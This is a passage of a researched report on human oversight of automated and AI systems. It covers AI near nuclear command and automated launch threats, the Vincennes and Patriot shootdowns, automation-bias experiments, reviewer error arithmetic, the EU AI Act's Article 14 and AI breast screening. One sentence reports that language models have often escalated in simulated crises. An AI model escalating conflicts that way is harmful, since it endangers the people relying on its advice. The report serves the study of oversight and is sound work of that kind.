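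AI can influence a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear command system. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communication systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. An analyst might use a language model to summarise a rival's troop movements, and the summary might reach nuclear planners with no sign of where it came from. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any such use, because leaders can't allow for a tool's weaknesses if they don't know anyone used it.

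The main rules concern human control. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, a statement of policy, calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, made a non-binding agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia has not. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states haven't agreed on what such promises mean, with limited clarity about terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". The handling of all three Cold War alarms would have satisfied a rule that only required a person to make the final decision.

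### Singer's case that people remain the danger

The strategist Peter W. Singer thinks researchers and governments worry too much about machines launching nuclear weapons. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no leader will hand that decision to a machine, but that AI is already making people more likely to choose war.

Some of Singer's reasons are technical. A system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist opponents who feed it misleading data, which has proved very hard, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Singer considers the political reasons more important. Leaders are very confident in their own judgment and would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Voters would punish any leader who proposed it, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI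 almost all of the time. Dictators are even less willing to share power, and China reserves launch authority for one man. Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI make the decision.

Armed forces also have little use for AI in a nuclear strike. They want it to find and hit thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that planners chose long ago. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

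Singer sees three ways in which AI nevertheless makes war more likely. The first is an arms race. Before the First World War, Germany could threaten Britain even with only 59% as many new capital ships, and China now deters the United States with about 16% as many warheads. With AI, however, leaders fear that a small lead could become decisive and permanent. They also can't be sure which uses of AI matter most, so each advance by a rival looks threatening.

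The second is miscalculation. Deepfakes and other AI-made propaganda have already misled heads of state, and military AI systems also make errors. Governments can count a rival's ships or missiles, but they can't easily measure how well its AI would perform in combat. In 1914 many generals wrongly believed that new technology favoured the attacker, which hastened the war, and Singer hears the same claim about AI today. Rival military systems may also interact for the first time in a real crisis, with unpredictable results.

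The third is lack of time. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to under ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas suggested. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came early, and officials had time to reject them. Singer therefore wants arms control to focus on weapons that shorten deliberation, and also wants better defences and better education of leaders about AI.

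Singer makes a good case that leaders won't give up the choice to start a war, but a weaker one about advice. A reader who replied to the essay doubted that a president would refuse to consult an adviser that knew more than any human, even as one adviser among many. Singer would presumably answer that leaders won't follow a machine against their own judgment, but advice helps form that judgment. The reader also doubted that states would never automate retaliation, and Singer's own point about time gives them a motive to do so. In 2019 the American defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system because new weapons leave so little time to decide.

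### Why a state might automate a nuclear threat

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation with Dead Hand, or Perimeter, a defensive system meant to ensure a response even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz notes disagreement over how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

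In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that an aggressor could also use automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. A threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the consequences won't deter the computer unless someone has programmed it to take them into account. Giving up control is an advantage in this game, contrary to Singer's assumption that leaders always want to keep it.

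*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants who read this version were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Each member of the public read one version, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

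| Participants | Believed chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO acts | Support for NATO action | Believed chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher with automation |
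| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference (28% and 26%) |

In the first study, 20% strongly opposed military action after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the ordinary one. The second study used milder wording, leaving out the sentence about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. Automation made the MPs more willing to back down but didn't make them think a strike was more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or that voters would more readily excuse them for backing down from an unprecedented machine.

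These effects are modest. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported military action under either threat. The scenario also told participants that the system existed, which a real government would struggle to prove. It would be unlikely to share its source code, and rivals would know that it had a reason to bluff. If the bluff worked, the government would get the benefit without automating anything. The experiments measure how a target might respond, so they can't show that any leader would accept the risk of building such a system.

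A leader who was losing a war, or who distrusted the army, might accept automated nuclear launch. Horowitz expects the temptation to automate to depend mainly on whether a country believes it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States has good reason to believe it could, while North Korea or Pakistan might feel less secure. Automation would be dangerous even if the target obeyed every demand. In the experiment's scenario, a false detection like the one in 1983 would launch a weapon, with nobody on duty to question the alarm.

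### Human hesitation as a safeguard

People's reluctance to use nuclear weapons makes nuclear threats harder to believe, but it may also have prevented nuclear war. Some researchers argue that fear, doubt and unwillingness to kill, which look like weaknesses in a soldier, have protected the world from false alarms. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine under pressure from American depth charges, reportedly opposed his captain's wish to fire a nuclear torpedo. Petrov also hesitated to report an attack, although his instruments indicated one. If that argument is right, removing people from the decision would remove a safeguard.

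The cases that support this view are also a biased sample, because if nobody had hesitated and a nuclear war had begun, few people would have survived to study it. People are not reliably cautious either. The submarine captain was not, and neither were the officers who ordered bomber crews to start their engines in 1980 after NORAD had told them it saw no attack. A government could build some caution into a machine, for example by requiring confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. A modern language model might well flag five missiles as an odd way to start a war, though models have often escalated in simulated crises. But a person who expects to live with the consequences has a reason to look for another explanation for a warning, while a programmer would have to decide in advance how hard a machine should look for one.

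Automation bias can make people hesitate less even when they still make the decision. Requiring a human in the loop preserves that hesitation only if the person has time, independent evidence and permission to disagree.

### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 try to provide those conditions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), published in September, endorses an appeal that Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued in Rome in July. It calls on the main nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to effective human control over any nuclear use. It also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. The firebreaks might stop a fast-moving error, but Perrow's theory suggests they could add new ways to fail. In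 November the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) again urged governments to turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, also from September, calls for regular independent reviews of nuclear and related systems. The reviews would take account of AI and look for ways a weapon might go off by accident, by mistake or without authority. They would address Sagan's worry about organisations that hide their errors, if the reviewers were truly independent. They could also uncover the indirect uses of AI that concern Shanahan, which a ban on automated launch would not cover.

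Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding ban on automated launch, which signatories would also write into their own laws. They admit that other countries might be unable to verify compliance, but think a public promise would make the consequences of cheating more serious. They also recommend threatening sanctions against any state that builds an automated launch system.

The Arms Control Association also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans that require prompt retaliation. This would give people more time to investigate any warning, whether the cause was a training tape, a faulty chip, a bright cloud or an AI model. Such a change is hard for a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore suggest that nuclear states strengthen the forces that would survive such a strike. That could make each state more willing to wait, but it could also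 feed the arms race that Singer describes, because rivals may see the new weapons as a threat.

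## Air-defence crews and experiments on trusting machine advice

Petrov had a few minutes to judge a machine's warning. The crew of a ship or missile battery under air attack may have less than a minute, so armed forces automated much of their air defence decades ago. Two American disasters show opposite ways such systems and their crews can fail. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from their Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system's software had misclassified.

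Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and found that they work in very similar ways. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles towards them. They identify an object by its position, speed and electronic emissions, and by its reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which prompts an aircraft to send a code. Crews can identify objects by hand, let the system pick out threats but decide themselves whether to fire, or let the system fire unless someone stops it. The Navy preferred to leave more of this work to people than the Army did.

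### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off on a short scheduled trip to Dubai. The flight left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew had reasons to expect an air attack, because intelligence reports had warned of an assault that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

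Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but sailors reported an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain gave permission to fire. All 290 people on the airliner died.

The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked correctly and that its recordings contradicted the sailors' reports. They thought stress and a fixation on the expected attack might have led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

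In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the disaster as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write instead that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. This fits the investigation better, and if the crew never took in the correct reading, they can't have distrusted it.

The way Aegis presented its data may have contributed. The large shared screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from smaller displays and work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators recommended changing this. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number during the encounter and reused the old one for a distant military aircraft that was descending. Some analysts think a sailor looked up the old number and read out the wrong aircraft's altitude, in which case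 the data were right but easy to misread.

Navy doctrine also encouraged crews to doubt the equipment. Several trained sailors took part in identifying an aircraft even when Aegis could do it alone. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF might malfunction, and told crews short of time to assume an aircraft was hostile if it didn't give the correct reply. The manual came out after the disaster, so it is evidence of the Navy's general outlook, not of what this crew had learned.

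### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft gave no valid identification friend-or-foe (IFF) reply. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired, killing both British airmen. On 2 April another Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

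In the first of the two shootings, the crew approved the launch. In the second, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered a battery to make its launchers ready in case they were needed. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired without an order as soon as the launchers were ready.

A British board of inquiry found many contributing causes of the Tornado's loss. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, the aircraft's IFF had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications and so did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The board also criticised the rules for firing and the crew's training.

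In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and described a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". It found that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic operation because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made this the default. That suited defence against a barrage of missiles, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile attack. Even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft eventually.

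Critics also blamed Army training, which relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) note in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the operators accepted the system's classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote one researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system".

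The Vincennes crew would probably have held their fire if they had relied more on Aegis, and the Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot operators had relied less on their system. Neither disaster therefore supports a general rule that people should have more control, or less. The machines' roles also differed, since someone watching Flight 655 without Aegis could have made the same mistake, but the Patriot operators had little reason to suspect a missile until their system reported one.

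Clearer altitude displays, among other changes, could have saved the airliner. Narrower criteria for recognising missiles, a working IFF or a link to headquarters could have saved the Tornado. An institution would have had to decide on most of these changes long before the crew went on duty, but it could decide well only if it knew how its machine was likely to fail.

### The classic experiment on automation bias

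Accidents can't show how often people trust a machine too much, because nobody records all the times a crew handled the machine's advice well. Experiments can measure this because researchers control when the machine is wrong and count how often people follow its advice.

In the best-known experiment, published in 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required them to press a button. Only half had an automated aid, which announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

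The aid did not flag six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 65% of the time. Almost a quarter of the students followed it all six times.

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer right where it failed. The aid therefore reduced the total number of errors but also caused errors that hardly anyone made without it, which people often treat as competing claims.

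The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. They still followed its bad advice, which suggests that they had stopped checking rather than that they were convinced.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire to look for. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an older experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an electronic checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire. Three-quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

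In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. The crew of the Vincennes may have made the same kind of error when they reported a descent. An expectation can distort what people see, whether it comes from a machine or an intelligence briefing.

### Experiments on military decisions

Most of the early research concerned aviation and used small American samples. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers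 described the adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in training.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. They also found that people followed advice most often when it came from a thoroughly trained human, but preferred an AI to a human when both were still in training.

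These percentages, however, combine responses to good and bad advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The curve therefore shows who is most easily influenced, which is not necessarily who makes the most errors. The survey also took place in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so the public may now be at a different point on the curve.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, members of the public followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in training.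 How well the adviser had been tested hardly affected the public's answers.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for both differences, so military training may explain it. But the two surveys were three years apart, and people who get into West Point may differ from other students in ways nobody measured. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

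Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The 702 participants each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions provided AI advice, so we would expect about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Many participants counted as rejecting correct advice may already have been right and had nothing to change.

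*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real military work by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky, who carried out the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when many bystanders were likely to die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

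That is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a wrong suggestion, because preferring human intelligence is different from being able to tell good targets from bad ones. People might approve too many strikes from both sources and still approve fewer from the AI. A reader of Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), which drew attention to the research, wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Shereshevsky also stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

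People may also ignore the machine altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that participants didn't necessarily take the decision aid's data into account. People who never consider the advice are neither biased towards it nor averse to it, but they don't benefit from the aid.

### Checking a machine's work

Many people who review AI output do duller work than pilots or officers. In an experiment on this kind of work, discussed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in them.

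The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that required specialist knowledge. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct figures.

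Beck and colleagues included no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have found the right figures more often alone. A different experiment isolated the effect of the AI label. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. The teachers deferred more to the machine than to a person, which is the opposite of what the Israeli personnel did.

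### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Skitka measured how often people missed events and followed bad instructions, Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their minds, and *Black Box Warfare* compared trust in a machine with trust in people. A group could score high on one measure and low on another without contradiction.

The stakes also affect whether people trust a machine's advice, but higher stakes don't always make them more sceptical. For an officer approving a strike on a building, the cautious choice is usually to refuse, so doubts about the AI lead to fewer strikes. For a battery crew who think a missile is heading towards them, waiting feels more dangerous than firing. Fear of a terrible mistake may have made the Israeli participants reject a machine's advice and the Patriot crew accept it. None of these experiments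 reproduced the danger of being the target, which is one reason to be careful about applying their results to air defence.

Another difference is how hard the machine's advice is to check. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at the evidence against the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Making evidence easier to find should reduce the weak form but would not help much with the strong form, where people need a reason to trust their own judgment. Beck's results suggest that workers who don't understand the rules can also look carefully at the right evidence and still miss the error.

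Training seems to help, at least if the West Point results reflect what the cadets had learned. Experience can make people rely on automation less or more. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged.

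Because of this last pattern, some experiments may underestimate automation bias in the workplace. Beck and colleagues scored their workers on a set of suggestions, more than half of which were wrong, and that would keep almost anyone alert. A reviewer who sees one error in a thousand cases has much less reason to keep checking.

### When a reviewer adds errors

A person who checks a machine can reject its correct decisions as well as its mistakes. The estimate of expected harm at the start of this account included only the mistakes that a reviewer missed, so it needs another term for the harm caused by rejecting correct decisions.

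Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of those errors, which removes 15 and leaves 35. The same reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 new errors. The total is now 54, more than without review. If the reviewer caught 60% of the machine's errors, the total would be 39.

| Share of machine errors caught | Machine errors left | Correct decisions wrongly overridden | Total errors |
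|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |

In general, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

where p is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. With an error rate of 5% and wrong overrides at 2%, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of errors to do any good. Beck's workers would have passed that test easily on spelling mistakes and failed it on mistakes about the rules.

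The more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the machine got only 10 of the 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who overrode 2% of its correct decisions would add about 20 errors. Even if the reviewer caught all 10 of the machine's mistakes, there would be about twice as many errors as with no reviewer. A reviewer who caught 60% of the mistakes would reduce the total number of errors only if they overrode fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions.

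These calculations treat all errors as equally bad. If each error caught would have done three times as much harm as each error added, the reviewer who caught only 30% would still be worth having, because preventing 15 serious errors would outweigh causing 19 lesser ones. A reviewer can also send a doubtful case to a specialist instead of overriding it, so a correct decision that the reviewer doubts may still stand. An organisation therefore needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch, which ones they catch, and what happens to the cases they question.

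### Bainbridge's ironies

In her short 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people tend to be poor at this job. She pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Designers often see operators as unreliable, yet they rely on them to handle the situations that were too hard to automate.

The operator has two main duties under this arrangement. The first is to watch a system that almost always works, which people do badly because they can't pay close attention for long when nothing happens. The second is to take over when the system fails. That requires skill, which fades without practice, and an understanding of what the system has been doing, which is hard to acquire in a few seconds. Operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems, so Bainbridge concluded that these systems might require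 the most spending on training.

If an organisation bought a machine because it considers more information than a person can, or does so faster, a person checking its decisions in real time can't repeat its work. They can only judge whether the results look plausible.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing 228 people, fits this account closely. Ice caused the aircraft's speed readings to disagree, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and failed to recognise it despite a repeated stall warning. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a confusing number of other alerts and the concern that pilots had become too dependent on automation. Pilots had little experience of stalls, which had become rare partly because automation prevented them. But automation has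 made flying much safer overall, so removing it would probably have led to more deaths.

Drivers of partly automated cars must also watch the system, with far less training. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had missed motorway exits while testing the company's Autopilot system because he was absorbed in emails and calls. American safety regulators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found that foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for inattentive drivers. Four months later the regulators opened an investigation into the steering feature and the update.

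### Article 14 and the remedies people have tried

Article 14, the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, would not cover Aegis or Patriot, because the Act exempts purely military systems. But the experiments are relevant to the high-risk civilian systems Article 14 does cover.

Its requirement that overseers be able to understand a system's limits makes sense, because they can hardly correct a system if they don't know what it does. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing added flight-control software without explaining it properly to pilots. The pilots could have overridden the software, but they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

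The requirement to stay aware of automation bias has weaker support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people trained about this bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but did not miss fewer problems when the aid failed to alert them. This makes sense, because a missing alert gives people nothing to question. The students in the 1999 experiment also knew that their aid could be wrong, and still followed most of its bad advice.

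For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone, but those crews worked together, so one member could rely on the other. Two people who check separately might do better if neither knows what the other decided.

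Researchers have tested several other remedies, with mostly disappointing results:

| Remedy | Tested by | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training about automation bias | Skitka and colleagues | Fewer wrong instructions followed, but no fewer problems missed |
| A second crew member | Skitka and colleagues | No improvement |
| Holding pilots accountable for their performance | Mosier and colleagues | No significant effect |
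| A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers | Beck and colleagues | No meaningful effect |
| Making reviewers enter the right figure when they reject one | Beck and colleagues | Fewer corrections, with accuracy of 68% compared with 66% |
| More detailed information about a target | Shereshevsky | No remaining preference for human intelligence over AI |

Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, even though the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable had failed. Those pilots may simply have been more careful people. The bonus in Beck's experiment was only 75 pence, and workers may have thought they had little chance of winning it. A larger incentive could still have an effect, though it wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rules.

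Requiring reviewers to enter the right figure led them to let more errors through, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not fall. A manager who counted only the missed errors would have wrongly concluded that the rule had made the reviewers worse.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding "friction" to make people think before they accept a recommendation. Software could prompt users to explain their reasons, or show them evidence against its own advice. Beck's results suggest that the effect depends on which choice takes more work. People are likely to accept more recommendations if rejecting them takes extra effort, and may reject more, including some that are right, if accepting them does. Either could be an improvement, depending on whether wrongly accepting or wrongly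 rejecting advice is more common, and which does more harm.

Article 14 names only over-reliance as a danger, although a reviewer who rejects too many correct decisions can also leave people worse off. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could appoint a trained person with full authority to overrule the system and still make more errors than it would have without that person. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes an earlier warning from the European Parliament that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, and that people who rely on AI lose chances to gain experience.

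An organisation can test how well its reviewers check decisions by planting cases with known answers among the real ones, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. It can plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch, and correct decisions to see how many they override. The planted errors would also give reviewers some of the practice at catching mistakes that they lose when the machine is reliable.

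## Breast screening and driverless taxis compared with human error

Hospitals can find out how many cancers their radiologists miss, because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, and police forces record car crashes. Researchers can therefore compare people and machines on real outcomes in both fields, which they can seldom do in air defence. Recent comparisons mostly favour the machines.

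### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Radiologists miss many of the cancers in screening mammograms (breast X-rays). According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's programme found only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each scan. The work is also monotonous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in understaffed programmes reading hundreds of images a week, most of them normal.

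Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results of the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme, held in Sweden, in The Lancet in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which software scored each scan for risk and a second radiologist read only the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests, but the programme delegated to the software the choice of who got a second reader.

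| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, that radiologists with AI found a significantly larger share of cancers in breast screening. They raised no more false alarms and had 44% less reading to do.

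Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they include those that the readers missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have harmed anyone. The gain also held for invasive cancers, which are more likely to be dangerous than those that have not spread into surrounding tissue.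 The trial shows that a programme can save radiologists a great deal of time without missing many more cancers, and perhaps while missing fewer, but it did not measure deaths, so it doesn't show that AI saved lives.

Another 2026 study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared AI with the first radiologist to read each scan in about 116,000 cases. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the radiologists found 7.5, but the AI would have called back 65 women per 1,000 instead of 55.

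### When the software misleads the radiologist

A trial's average combines the cases the software got right with those it got wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues separated them in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

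This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the gap exaggerates the harm. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. As Sánchez notes, software in clinical use is also wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

Experience gave more protection in another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. It tested how readers of brain scans responded when AI flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way.

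Software can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British radiology readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it.

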